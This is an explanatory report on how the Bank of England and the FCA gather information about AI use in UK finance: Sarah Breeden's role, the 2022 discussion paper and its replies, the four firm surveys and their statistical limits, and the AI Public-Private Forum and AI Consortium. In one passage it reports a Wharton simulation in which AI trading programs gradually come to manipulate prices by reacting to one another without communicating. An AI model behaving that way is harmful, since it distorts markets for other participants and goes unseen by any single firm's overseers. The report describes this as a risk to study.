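# Sarah Breeden and the Bank of England's surveys and forums on AI in finance

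## Who is Sarah Breeden, and why does the Bank of England ask firms about AI?

Sarah Breeden is Deputy Governor for Financial Stability at the Bank of England, the UK's central bank. The Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) lists her as a member of its Financial Policy Committee (FPC), which is responsible for the stability of the financial system as a whole. She also co-chairs the AI Consortium, a forum where financial firms, technology suppliers and academics discuss AI with the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat customers and behave in markets.

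The Consortium began in May 2025. It followed the AI Public-Private Forum (AIPPF), which started in October 2020, ran for one year and published its final report in February 2022. The Bank and the FCA have also surveyed firms about their use of AI, in 2019, 2022, 2024 and 2026. Despite their legal powers over banks, the regulators need these surveys and forums largely because Britain has written almost no rules about AI in finance.

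### The regulators and their remits

The Bank's mission is to keep prices and the financial system stable, and it directly supervises some financial infrastructure, such as clearing houses and payment systems. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) is the part of the Bank that supervises the soundness of banks and insurers. Its chief executive, who is also a deputy governor, is Katharine Braddick, according to International Adviser's *UK watchdogs to oversee tech providers operating in UK financial services*. Breeden therefore does not run the supervision of individual banks. The FCA is separate from the Bank and is responsible for protecting consumers, keeping markets honest and promoting competition. It regulates high-street banks alongside the PRA, and is the sole regulator of credit brokers.

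The FPC looks for dangers to the financial system as a whole and tries to remove or reduce them, but it does not supervise firms. Regulators call this concern with the whole system macroprudential, and they call the PRA's concern with the safety of individual firms microprudential. AI can cause both kinds of problem.

Some large banks use their own models to estimate how likely borrowers are to default and how much the bank would then lose. Those estimates help determine how much capital the bank must hold against losses. If such a bank adopts a machine learning model, which a program builds from data rather than from rules a person wrote, the model may predict past defaults better than its predecessor, but nobody at the bank may be able to explain its ratings. If the economy changes and the old patterns stop holding, the model's estimates become less accurate, and the bank may end up with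 too little capital without knowing it. This example comes from the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2022), a joint discussion paper with the FCA usually called DP5/22. In *Engaging with the machine*, Breeden (2024) raised a more specific version of the problem, asking how anyone can establish whether a model that rates sub-prime mortgages as low-risk has made an error or found a real pattern.

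Macroprudential risk can arise even when every firm's model works properly. Suppose many trading firms use similar models, trained on similar data, and so buy the same assets, partly with borrowed money. If a shock pushes prices down, firms sell to limit their losses, which pushes prices down further and forces firms that had been comfortable to sell too. Each firm may have managed its own risks sensibly. But the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025), which sets out the FPC's view, explains that a firm may not take into account how its sales affect the market when others are also selling. A supervisor who examined the firms one at a time could miss this risk.

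### The same rules whatever the technology

The regulators have so far responded to both dangers with a technology-agnostic approach (DP5/22 calls it "technology-neutral"), which applies the same rules to a firm whatever technology it uses. A bank must manage its data, models and suppliers properly, whether the model is a spreadsheet or a neural network. Breeden defended this approach by arguing that rules about outcomes do not require regulators to foresee how a technology will develop. However, DP5/22 still allows for rules and guidance on particular technologies where they seem appropriate, and the FCA had already published guidance on cloud computing.

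Regulation of AI in finance relies mainly on three existing sets of rules. One is SS1/23, the PRA's May 2023 statement of model risk management principles for banks. Under it, the PRA expects banks to identify their models and grade their risk, to govern, build and use them with care, to have independent reviewers validate them, and to limit the damage when they go wrong. The principles cover all types of model, though Breeden (2026), in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, noted that the PRA deliberately included factors relevant to AI. They do not apply to insurers or asset managers.

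The Senior Managers and Certification Regime makes named individuals answerable for what happens in their part of a firm. In banks, insurers and the larger FCA-regulated firms, each activity has a senior manager with overall responsibility for it, including any AI it uses. If that area breaks the rules, regulators can take action against the manager personally, provided they can show that the manager failed to take the steps a person in that position could reasonably have taken. There is no senior management role specifically for AI. The chief operations officer is usually responsible for technology, and the chief risk officer for risk controls.

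The regime for critical third parties lets the financial regulators oversee suppliers that they do not otherwise supervise. HM Treasury (2024) traces it to the FPC's conclusion in 2021 that reliance on a few cloud and other providers could increase risks to financial stability without more direct oversight. A 2023 Act then allowed the Treasury to designate a supplier as critical, which places it under the joint oversight of the Bank, the PRA and the FCA. The regime came into force on 1 January 2025 (HSF Kramer, *HM Treasury makes first designations under UK CTP regime*), but the Treasury designated no suppliers for the first eighteen months. In January 2026 the Treasury Committee of the House of Commons called for the major AI and cloud providers to be designated by the end of the year (Morrison Foerster, *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*). In July the Treasury designated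 the first four suppliers, Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle (FCA, *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury*, 2026). It added five more in November, including BlackRock and Bloomberg, which brought the total to nine (Wraight, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*, 2026).

The regime addresses a supplier's failure or disruption. A firm that uses a supplier's model remains responsible for whether the model gives sound answers, and Breeden conceded that a firm may find this hard to judge when it cannot see how the model works.

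### Why the regulators have to ask

Rules that do not single out AI produce little information about it. When a bank replaces a conventional credit model with a machine learning one, its basic duties stay the same, and the change may not show up in the figures that regulators routinely monitor. The Bank of England's 2025 paper acknowledges, on the FPC's behalf, that firms use AI as an input to many internal processes and that its effects may not appear promptly in market data or in measures of firms' resilience. A register of AI systems, or a licence for the riskier ones, would also give the authorities a running count. Britain has neither for finance, and the paper mentions reports of AI-related incidents only as a source the FPC might want in future.

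A survey of AI also needs its own definition of the term, because the regulators' rulebooks don't contain one. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), the report on the third survey, used a very broad definition, the simulation of human intelligence by machines. This includes statistical techniques that some firms have used for a decade or more, as well as the latest language models.

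Supervisors directly question individual firms about AI, and the PRA made AI one of its supervisory priorities for 2026. But the FPC also needs to know whether many firms are moving in the same direction. It therefore combines what supervisors hear with the survey, the Consortium and the Bank's regular talks with market participants, some of them at firms the Bank does not regulate. In her letter to the Treasury Committee, Breeden called this engagement "crucial" for understanding how firms use AI now and where adoption is heading.

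The Bank asks firms about AI to support growth, which is a secondary objective, as well as to understand the risks. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) cites this objective as a reason for three meetings in late 2025 at which banks and insurers described what was holding back their use of AI. A&O Shearman's *BoE and PRA Response On AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the government also asked the Bank and the PRA for a plan to enable safe innovation with AI, and for a yearly account of how their supervision supports it.

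Regulators who ask firms about AI learn only what the firms know about themselves and are willing to tell. The 2026 survey was voluntary, as Whittaker (2026) noted in *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*.

### The 2022 discussion paper and the replies

The regulators also asked firms about the rules. On 11 October 2022, the same day as their second survey, the Bank and the FCA published DP5/22 in response to the AIPPF's final report, which had made clear that the private sector wanted regulators to help firms adopt AI safely. DP5/22 reviewed the existing law and put nineteen questions to anyone with an interest. The issue underlying most of them was whether regulators could manage AI by clarifying existing rules or needed a new approach.

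DP5/22 asked some specific questions, including whether the rulebooks should define AI and whether regulators should explain what "reasonable steps" means for a senior manager whose department relies on AI, given that the existing guidance dated from a time when software that made its own decisions was less common. It also asked whether to create a Prescribed Responsibility for AI, a formal duty that each firm would have to assign to one named senior manager, but suggested that AI was arguably not yet important or pervasive enough in firms to justify the change.

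The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2023), feedback statement FS2/23, summarises 54 responses without naming the respondents. Most opposed putting a definition of AI in the rulebooks, which they thought would quickly become outdated, cover too much or too little, and encourage firms to game it. They were more receptive to guidance, and one suggestion was "live" guidance that regulators would update periodically with examples of good practice. Most also wanted guidance on "reasonable steps", provided it was practical, though some feared that more guidance would duplicate or confuse what already existed.

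Most respondents opposed making a named senior manager responsible for AI. Several argued that AI had too many uses within a firm for one person to answer for all of them, and that existing responsibilities already covered it or could be made to. Many wanted accountability to stay with the business area that used the system. Two respondents worried about overloading the chief operations officer, who would probably get the job. A minority thought a named person would have an incentive to oversee AI properly, and two respondents added that regulators would gain a single point of contact.

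Industry bodies made up almost a quarter of respondents and banks a further fifth. Firms like these would have borne the cost of a new duty, so their opposition is weak evidence that the existing duties suffice. Most respondents said that firms' governance structures could already cope with AI or were being adapted to do so, yet several asked the regulators to clarify where accountability for an AI system's results lies within a firm, which casts some doubt on whether the structures work. Many respondents also saw no regulatory barriers to safe adoption, and Breeden cited this finding in support of the technology-agnostic approach in both her 2024 speech and her 2026 letter. The finding suggests that the rules were not holding firms back, but it does not show whether they contain the risks.

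FS2/23 made no proposals, and the regulators did not follow it with AI rules. SS1/23 had already come out, between the discussion paper and the feedback statement. In April 2024 the Bank, the PRA and the FCA published papers setting out their approach. Hogan Lovells' *The FCA, Bank of England and PRA issue their strategic approach* took them to mean that prescriptive rules on AI were unlikely for the foreseeable future. In October 2025 the PRA met chief risk officers to discuss how SS1/23 applies to machine learning, including how far a bank must be able to explain a model and how independent reviewers should test it. In her letter of April 2026, Breeden promises to build further on the principles in SS1/23. She mentions neither a named senior manager for AI nor guidance on "reasonable steps".

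The letter also rejects the Treasury Committee's charge that the Bank was taking a "wait and see" approach, but says the technology-agnostic approach remains under review. Three months later Breeden (2026), in *Agents of change*, observed that the frameworks were not built with autonomous AI agents in mind, which carry out a task in several steps and can act on their own. Seers (2026), reporting for Reuters, saw this as a possible shift after years of insistence that existing rules were enough.

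### Timeline

- **2019:** The Bank and the FCA carry out their first joint survey.
- **October 2020:** The AIPPF starts work.
- **February 2022:** The AIPPF publishes its final report.
- **11 October 2022:** The second survey report and DP5/22 appear.
- **May 2023:** The PRA issues SS1/23.
- **26 October 2023:** FS2/23 summarises the replies to DP5/22.
- **22 April 2024:** The Bank, the PRA and the FCA respond to the government's White Paper on AI regulation.
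- **21 November 2024:** The third survey report appears.
- **9 April 2025:** The FPC sets out its view of AI and financial stability.
- **May 2025:** The Bank and the FCA establish the AI Consortium.
- **July 2026:** The fourth survey opens, with a deadline of 31 July.

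## What have the four surveys found, and how far can they be trusted?

The Bank and the FCA published their fourth survey on 26 October 2026. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 86% of the firms that replied use AI. Most of those that answered the detailed questions also use AI agents, but very few let agents act with broad autonomy. The surveys are good evidence about the firms that took part, but weaker evidence about the whole industry or how quickly it is changing, because the regulators never drew a random sample and the questions changed along with the technology.

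### The 2026 survey

Banks, insurers, investment firms and other financial companies sent in 196 replies, but only 105 firms completed the full survey, which contained the detailed questions about agents. The headline percentages are therefore shares of different totals. The 86% using AI appears to be a share of all 196 firms, which would mean about 169 users. Among the 105 firms, 80% (about 84) had deployed agents and a further 14% planned to within a year. The 2% with broadly autonomous agents amounts to two firms.

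Firms that use AI the most may well be more willing to finish a long questionnaire about it, so the 80% may not hold for the other 91 firms. The share of all 196 firms that use agents could be anywhere from 43%, if none of those 91 does, to 86%, if every AI user among them does.

The 80% also depends on what counts as an agent. Firms could report agents with several degrees of independence: 80% used agents for decision support, where a person still decides, 46% had agents that execute actions within predefined rules, and 22% had agents that need human approval only for certain actions. Since 80% is also the share using agents at all, the headline figure may include many firms whose agents do little more than advise employees. The most common types were productivity tools and coding agents. Alexander and Xiao (2026), in *An agentic bank?*, advise treating claims of AI adoption sceptically,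 partly because there is no clear definition. Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules* cites a survey by a Cambridge research centre that put the use of agentic AI at 52% of finance firms. A difference in sample, date or definition could explain the gap.

Two firms are too few to say much about autonomy across the industry. Even in a random sample of 105, a count of two would be compatible with a true share of anywhere from about 0.2% to 7%. The 2024 survey also reported 2%, but that was the share of use cases that firms described as fully autonomous, while the 2026 figure is a share of firms. The matching percentages are therefore no evidence that autonomy has stood still. A bank with one autonomous system among a hundred would count as a whole firm in the 2026 figure, but as only one use case in a hundred in the 2024 figure.

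Firms were most cautious about trading and payments. No more than 9% of the full-survey firms used agents, or expected to within a year, for any of the sensitive tasks DIGIT lists: executing trades, initiating payments and approving outcomes for customers. By comparison, 16% used agents for automated messages to customers, or 34% including planned use. 凤凰网财经's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on the Financial Times, reports that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not allow AI to make trading decisions by itself. The survey answers concern agents, so they exclude the older trading algorithms that already place orders without a person approving each one.

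Reliance on suppliers grew most in the systems that firms consider important. Third-party implementations rose from 33% of all reported AI systems in 2024 to 39% in 2026, and from 35% to 53% of those that firms rated as highly material. If both 2026 percentages refer to the same set of systems, a third-party system was about 1.8 times as likely as an in-house one to be rated highly material. In 2024 the two were almost equally likely to get that rating. Firms rate their own systems, so part of the change could come from firms grading them differently.

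凤凰网财经 reports that only 24% of firms claimed a deep understanding of their third-party AI systems, and 81% relied mainly on assurances from the supplier. It does not specify whether these percentages cover all respondents or only those that completed the full survey. Limited understanding and reliance on suppliers are a problem for a regime that holds firms responsible for the models they buy. Even an accurate assurance from a supplier does not replace the independent validation that the PRA expects of banks. DIGIT reports that 34% of respondents cited limited transparency as a constraint on using third-party AI, and 40% cited information security and operational resilience.

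Firms ranked the amplification of cyber risk as the greatest danger to the financial system as a whole. DIGIT reports that 57% rated the current risk of large-scale cyber attacks involving AI as high or severe, and 80% gave that rating for the next one to three years. Their opinion carries some weight because they have direct experience of cyber attacks, but they are less well placed to judge risks that arise between firms. 凤凰网财经 describes a simulation by Wharton researchers in which AI trading programs could gradually come to manipulate prices by responding to one another's moves, without communicating. No single firm could report such a pattern, because each sees only its own programs.

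Of the full-survey firms, 94% had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only about half reported each of three checks: ongoing monitoring, tests for data leakage and periodic system reviews. Writing a policy takes less work than continuous checking, so the lower figures are probably the better guide to how closely firms control their AI.

### The surveys of 2019, 2022 and 2024

The Bank calls the survey biennial, though the first two were three years apart. In 2019 and 2022 the regulators chose which firms to approach. In 2026 the FCA hosted the questionnaire online and, according to Burges Salmon's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*, all firms were welcome to complete it.

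| Survey | Firms asked | Replies | Subject | Headline result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 287 | 106 | Machine learning | Two thirds using it |
| 2022 | 168 | 71 | Machine learning | 72% using or developing it |
| 2024 | Not stated | 118 | AI, defined as the simulation of human intelligence by machines | 75% using it, 10% planning to within three years |
| 2026 | Open to all regulated firms | 196, of which 105 in full | AI and machine learning, including generative AI and agents | 86% using it |

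In the 2024 survey, the most common kind of model was gradient boosting, with 32% of use cases. This method combines many small decision trees, each built to correct the errors of those before it, and it works well on tables of figures such as customers' payment histories. Foundation models accounted for 17% of use cases. They were most common in legal departments and human resources, where they made up 29% and 28% of use cases. In 2026, generative AI accounted for 56% of reported systems. Although foundation models and generative AI are overlapping rather than identical categories, a difference this large almost certainly reflects a real change in what the responding firms use.

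Firms told the Bank of England in 2024 that 55% of their AI use cases involved some automated decision-making. Of these, 24% were semi-autonomous, meaning the system could make a range of decisions but left critical or ambiguous ones to a person. If the report's wording is exact, that is about 13% of all use cases. Fully autonomous systems made up 2% of all use cases.

Firms considered most of these AI use cases minor, rating 62% as low materiality, 22% as medium and 16% as high. They rated foundation model use cases lower still, with 71% low and 12% high. High ratings were most common in general insurance, risk and compliance, and retail banking, where errors could affect customers or a firm's finances.

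In 2024 the regulators also asked firms how well they understood the AI they used. Among firms using AI or planning to, 34% claimed complete understanding and 46% only partial understanding. The report attributes the gaps in understanding largely to third-party models. The 24% figure from 2026 does not show a fall from 34%, because it concerns only systems bought from suppliers, while the 2024 question covered all of a firm's AI, including models it had built itself.

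It is also unclear what firms meant when they claimed "complete understanding". Of the firms already using AI, 81% used some method of explaining their models. The most popular method ranked a model's inputs by their overall influence. Shapley values, also common, estimate how much each input contributed to a prediction by considering the possible combinations of inputs. These methods can show that income mattered more than age in a credit decision, but they do not establish that the model has learned a sound rule or will still work in a recession.

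In 2024, firms already ranked cybersecurity as the largest systemic risk, ahead of critical third-party dependencies and the use of common data or models. They expected the risk from third-party dependencies to grow the most. Some 62% of firms said data protection and privacy regulation constrained adoption to some degree, more than named any other regulatory constraint. More firms, 81%, reported a shortage of talent as a constraint, and a quarter called it a large one.

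### Has adoption really risen?

The headline results (two thirds, 72%, 75%, 86%) do not all count the same thing, so they can't be compared directly. The 72% in 2022 combined firms using machine learning with firms developing it. In the 2024 report, the regulators split this into 58% using and 14% planning to use. Between the 2022 and 2024 surveys, the headline figure rose 3 points, from 72% to 75%, but the share of firms already using the technology rose 17 points, from 58% to 75%. If planned use is included in both years, the rise is 13 points, from 72% to 85%.

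The 17-point comparison is the right one for current use, so the next issue is whether chance could explain it. Had both groups of firms been random samples, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.58 × 0.42 / 71 + 0.75 × 0.25 / 118) ≈ 0.071, or 7.1 points.

A rise of 17 points is about 2.4 standard errors. If use had not changed, chance would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, less than 2% of the time. By the same method, and assuming 196 replies, the rise from 75% in 2024 to 86% in 2026 is about 2.3 standard errors.

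The calculation accounts only for random sampling error, but the respondents were not a random sample. The regulators chose which firms to approach, and the firms decided whether to answer. In 2022, 97 of the 168 firms approached did not reply. About 41 of the 71 respondents were using machine learning. If none of the other 97 firms used it, the true share among those approached was 24%. If all of them did, it was 82%. Neither extreme is likely, but a standard error of a few points does not reflect how wide this range is.

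A change in which firms reply can also look like a change in use. Suppose that half of all firms use AI at the time of two successive surveys. In the first, users and non-users are equally likely to reply, so the result is 50%. In the second, after two years of excitement about chatbots, users are twice as likely to reply as non-users, so reported use rises to 67% although actual use hasn't changed. Nobody has shown that this happened between 2022 and 2024, but it would not have required an extraordinary bias in who replied.

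The mix of sectors matters for the same reason. In 2024 UK banks supplied 50 of the 118 replies, insurers 19 and international banks 18. AI was in use at 95% of the insurers and 94% of the international banks, compared with about 66% of the other respondents. If twice as many insurers and international banks had replied, with the same rates of use, the overall figure would have been about 80% instead of 75%. The regulators warned in 2026 that changes in respondents and in the survey's scope limit comparison with earlier years.

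The surveys' subject also changed. Those of 2019 and 2022 covered machine learning, while the 2024 definition of AI also includes software that imitates human judgement without learning from data. The effect was probably modest in 2024, since the most common models, such as gradient boosting and random forests, would have counted as machine learning in 2022 too. A broader definition raises the share of firms using AI only if it brings in firms that had no machine learning. The spread of generative AI makes this much easier, because a small firm that has never built a model can become a user of AI by buying its staff a chatbot subscription.

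Use of AI among the responding firms has very likely grown since 2022, though the exact size of the increase in percentage points means little. Every like-for-like comparison shows a rise, and the two latest rises are too large to be easily explained by chance.

### Large firms and self-reporting

Surveys of businesses in general give much lower figures for AI adoption in finance. The government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* cites a survey from early 2025 in which 21% of firms in finance and real estate had adopted AI, compared with 16% across the economy. In the regulators' 2024 survey, the figure was about 75%. The two surveys are not directly comparable because the 21% includes property companies, but firm size probably explains much of the gap. Across the economy, larger firms were more than twice as likely as smaller ones to have adopted AI. The FCA regulates tens of thousands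 of firms, many of them small, while the replies to the 2024 survey came mainly from banks and insurers.

General surveys can also find high rates of AI use, but a firm can truthfully say it uses AI when very little of its work depends on it. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in Britain, the United States, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms actively use AI. Yet the executives used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years.

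Large firms have even more influence on the percentages of use cases. The median firm in the 2024 survey had 9 use cases, but the median was 39 for large UK banks and 49 for large international ones. About nine firms had more than 50 each, or at least 459 in total, while the roughly fifty firms with ten or fewer had at most 500 between them. The finding that a third of use cases came from third parties therefore reflects practice at a few big institutions much more than at a typical firm.

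The tilt towards large firms makes the surveys a poor guide to small lenders and brokers, and so to much of what the FCA regulates. It matters less for the FPC, because a large bank's failure endangers the financial system, unlike a small broker's. Even so, a percentage of firms counts a global bank and a small building society equally, so the FPC cannot read it as a share of lending or trading.

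All four surveys also rely on firms to describe themselves correctly. Firms can't use their answers to advertise, because the regulators publish only anonymous totals, but they have reason to present their controls in a good light to their own regulator. In 2024 the Bank of England thanked the supervisors of surveyed firms for supporting the process. Answers about governance and understanding are probably more flattering than answers about which business areas use AI.

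Some errors will be unintentional, because firms cannot count AI they don't know they have, such as a model inside purchased software. In 2024, firms named embedded or "hidden" models among the risks they expected to grow most. The technical answers are also hard to reconcile. Firms classed 17% of use cases as foundation models but only 10% as transformers, although nearly all large language models are transformers. Some firms may have put purchased language models in a separate category, "third-party or proprietary" models, perhaps because they did not know how those models were built.

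### What the concentration figures count

In 2024 the regulators asked each firm to list its top three providers of cloud computing, models and data. The three providers named most often in each category accounted for 73% of the names listed for cloud computing, 44% for models and 33% for data. These percentages do not measure the providers' share of the industry's AI, whether by spending, computing or number of customers affected.

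The top three providers' share of mentions can differ widely from their share of the work. Suppose ten firms each do 90% of their AI work on the same cloud and divide the rest between two small suppliers that no other firm uses. Together the firms name providers 30 times. The shared cloud is named ten times, so the top three providers get 12 of the 30 mentions, or 40%, although one company carries 90% of the work. Suppose instead that each firm does 90% of its work with a supplier of its own and uses the same two big clouds for the rest. The top three then get 21 of the 30 mentions, or 70%, although the two shared clouds carry 10% of the work.

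Trends in the counts are still informative. The top three model providers' share rose from 18% in 2022 to 44% in 2024, which suggests that firms were converging on the same few suppliers. The share for data rose from 25% to 33%, while the share for cloud fell somewhat. In 2026 the three largest providers accounted for 79% of reported cloud and compute relationships, 6 points more than in 2024. Both figures count links between firms and suppliers, but the 2026 label adds compute to cloud, so part of the increase may reflect a wider category. Breeden told the Treasury Committee in April 2026 that members of the AI Consortium were working on the risks of concentration.

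Counting the suppliers that firms name helps show how many firms a single failure could reach. A faulty software update from one supplier, for example, could disrupt many firms at once. The harm to each firm would depend on how much of its work relied on that supplier and how quickly it could move that work elsewhere. The count can also miss indirect dependence. If a bank buys models from three companies that all run on the same cloud, one outage could stop all three models.

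## What have the two public-private forums done?

The Bank and the FCA have used two forums to discuss AI with people who work on it in finance. The discussions have covered questions that can't be answered by counting suppliers, such as why firms depend on them and what a bank does when a supplier changes a model at short notice. The AIPPF published a report in 2022, and later regulatory papers took up part of its advice. The AI Consortium has described several dangers that a questionnaire could easily miss, but its advice comes mostly from regulated firms and their suppliers, and little of the work behind it is public.

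### The AI Public-Private Forum

Mark Carney, then Governor of the Bank, announced the AIPPF in a 2019 speech. The Bank of England's terms of reference for it, *Artificial Intelligence Public-Private Forum*, present it as a continuation of that year's survey. More than 100 people applied to join, and the regulators chose 21 from banks, insurers, technology companies and universities. Dave Ramsden, the Bank's Deputy Governor for Markets and Banking, co-chaired it with Sheldon Mills, and later Jessica Rusu, of the FCA. The forum ran for one year, met four times and held workshops on data, model risk and governance.

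The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Public-Private Forum final report* (2022) covers data, models and governance, because problems in data affect models, which then create problems for management. The forum's members traced many of AI's risks to data rather than algorithms, and warned that firms' existing quality checks might not cope with the volume and variety of data that AI uses. They thought most model risks were familiar from older models, but that AI's scale, speed and complexity could make them worse. On governance, they suggested that each firm have a central body to set standards for AI, while the business areas using it remain accountable for the results.

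The members asked regulators to clarify how existing rules apply to AI, to illustrate this with case studies, and to identify the riskiest uses. DP5/22 took up the request for clarity eight months later. The PRA also asked a specific question about AI when it consulted on the principles in SS1/23, and responded to the answers in its *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023). Practical examples took longer. The FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026), a collection of good and poor practice, in October 2026, more than four years after the AIPPF's report.

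The AIPPF also recommended an industry consortium to develop common standards and wanted civil society to take part in future discussions. The AI Consortium has a similar name, but the regulators run it and it has no members from consumer groups.

### Who sits on the AI Consortium

In September 2024 the Bank invited applications for about 30 places on the Consortium, as Payment Expert (2024) reported. Applicants described their experience in up to 500 words and suggested a topic for discussion. Under the Bank's terms of reference, members are unpaid, must declare conflicts of interest, and speak for themselves rather than their employers. The Consortium cannot make decisions, and the regulators do not have to act on its views. Its discussions do not signal future policy.

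Breeden and Sarah Pritchard of the FCA opened the first meeting on 2 May 2025. Pritchard, who had become the FCA's deputy chief executive, handed over the role of co-chair to David Geale, its executive director for payments and digital finance. Geale first attended in that role in February 2026.

The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium List of participants* named 26 members in April 2026:

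| Type of organisation | Members | Names |
|---|---|---|
| Banks and building societies | 9 | Allica Bank, Commerzbank, Goldman Sachs, HSBC, JP Morgan, Lloyds, Nationwide, Santander, Starling |
| Insurers | 2 | Ageas UK, Pension Insurance Corp |
| Payments and market infrastructure | 2 | LSEG, Mastercard |
| Large technology and data suppliers | 3 | Amazon Web Services, Bloomberg, Microsoft |
| Smaller technology and fintech companies | 4 | Axyon AI, Fluency, Holistic AI, MillTech |
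| Universities and research institutes | 3 | Alan Turing Institute, Bayes Business School, University of Surrey |
| Trade body | 1 | techUK |
| Independent | 2 | – |

Nobody on the list works for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which develop the most capable AI models. Microsoft and Amazon Web Services sell access to other companies' models as well as their own. Their staff can explain how banks buy and run another company's model, but may not know how its developer trained it or why the developer changed it.

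Membership belongs to the individual, so a member who leaves cannot automatically pass the seat to a colleague. Two members who joined from Revolut and Schroders now sit as independents. But when the original members from JP Morgan and Lloyds left, the regulators replaced them with people from the same banks, so they probably value the institution as well as the person.

The Treasury, the Information Commissioner's Office (the data protection regulator), the competition authority and the communications regulator Ofcom have sent observers, who may speak only when a co-chair invites them to. Jonathan Hall, an external member of the FPC, attended in October 2025.

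### What the four workshops argued

At the launch, members raised concerns including dependence on suppliers and similar models, fraud, and biased credit scoring, according to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2025). Four workshops followed, on explainability, contagion, concentration and "edge cases", according to the Bank's October 2025 minutes. None was on biased credit scoring, one of the concerns that most directly affects consumers.

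Participants in the explainability workshop concluded that firms should assess a generative AI system as a whole. For example, a bank's system for answering complaints might combine a language model with written instructions, a search tool that finds the bank's policies, and a filter that blocks certain replies. If the supplier updates the model, the replies may get worse even though the bank has changed nothing. Participants therefore wanted firms to test both the complete system and its parts, and to judge explainability by whether people can understand how the system reaches decisions and whether it behaves as intended.

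Evidence from supervisors supports the emphasis on behaviour. The PRA's *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (2025), a set of slides for chief risk officers, cites research by PRA staff on Shapley values and similar methods for explaining models. These methods assume that a model's inputs are unrelated. When inputs are correlated, as they usually are in large datasets, the methods can rank the wrong ones as important.

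The workshop's other proposal needs more caution. The workshop found that firms often classify generative AI as high-risk under SS1/23, and suggested letting them take mitigating factors into account so that controls could be more proportionate. This would give some firms another way to underrate their models. The PRA had found firms whose model inventories contradicted their own policies, for example by listing AI models as low complexity when the policy set medium as the minimum.

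At the contagion workshop, members distinguished fast failures from slow ones. Many firms may notice a major supplier's outage within minutes. But if many firms use similar models, their errors can build up gradually and may be visible only to someone who compares the firms. Members gave the example of firms whose programs become alike because they all use the same AI coding tools.

A calculation shows why comparison matters. Suppose 20 lenders each make 1,000 loans, and their similar models all predict that 5% of borrowers will default when the true rate is 6%. Each lender expects 50 defaults and sees about 60. If defaults are independent, the standard deviation of each lender's count is

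√(1,000 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 6.9 defaults.

Ten extra defaults at one lender are about 1.5 standard deviations, which the lender could easily explain as bad luck. Across all 20 lenders, there are about 1,200 defaults instead of 1,000. The standard deviation is about 31, so the excess is about 6.5 standard deviations, far too large to be chance. A weak economy can also raise defaults everywhere, so a supervisor would have to rule that out before attributing the excess to the models.

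Workshop participants therefore wanted supervisors to ask whether the financial system as a whole can observe, test and contain AI systems, as well as whether each firm uses them safely. They also wanted firms to set clear limits on what agents may do. According to the Bank of England's February 2026 minutes, some members warned that if firms relied on a kill switch to shut a system down in an emergency, it could also block payments across the financial system. Others questioned whether AI-driven markets pose risks that older algorithmic trading did not. The reply was that AI can behave less predictably and operate on a larger scale, but the minutes contain no estimate of how likely or costly AI-driven contagion would be.

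Participants in the concentration workshop argued that firms have few alternatives to the main suppliers of models and computing power. Suppliers may also change a model at short notice. In their replies to DP5/22, firms had complained that suppliers did not always provide enough information for effective oversight, according to Linklaters' *UK regulators sum up industry views on AI in financial services*.

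To support its argument, the workshop surveyed its members' professional contacts. The answers suggested that firms rely more on online AI services than on models they host themselves, which may make a supplier harder to replace. The minutes do not give the number of replies, and the contacts probably work for firms much like the members' own. The workshop also considered the concentration of skilled staff, and proposed training in running and governing language models.

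The edge cases workshop studied novel applications to which a firm's usual controls do not readily apply. It proposed four steps for dealing with failures: identify what kind of failure has occurred, detect how it shows up in practice, establish the minimum evidence needed to diagnose it, and contain it with controls prepared in advance.

Suppose a bank lets an AI agent issue refunds. The bank might define refunds that break its policy as one type of failure beforehand, and choose a sudden rise in the average refund as the warning sign. Staff would need the agent's activity log and the current version of its instructions to find the cause. Once refunds passed a daily limit, ordinary software would stop the agent from paying more. Much of this is conventional incident planning, but an agent can make many payments before anyone diagnoses the fault, so the bank needs the limit in place from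 the start.

Members also asked whether controls tailored to particular AI systems are compatible with technology-agnostic regulation. Some replied that principles such as consumer protection apply to any technology. Workshop participants added that a firm may still need special controls, such as an automatic cut-off, for a risky system. The regulator's rules can therefore stay general while a firm's own controls are specific to AI.

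### Agents, human review and frontier models

In June 2026 Breeden and Geale asked members what the latest frontier models (the most capable AI models) meant for finance. According to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), members first discussed cyber security, citing Anthropic's Mythos model. They called for cooperation across sectors and borders. Some thought AI was advancing much faster than before. Members wanted to test plans against even faster progress, for example in payments by AI agents, and suggested standardising reports of AI incidents so that firms could learn from one another's failures.

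The next month the Bank started a separate forum for the cyber problem. Systemically important banks and financial infrastructure companies use it to share their experience of using frontier AI for cyber defence, according to the Bank's *Frontier AI Information Sharing Forum (FAISF)* (2026). The FCA, the Treasury and the National Cyber Security Centre also take part.

The co-chairs asked whether firms knew what good practice looks like for an agent's "harness", the software that manages how a model runs and interacts with other systems. One important control separates the model's reasoning, which can vary, from the fixed code that takes action. For example, a model might propose a payment, but ordinary code would check the amount and recipient before sending it. Members thought techniques for setting such limits were increasingly well established, though people meant different things by "harness".

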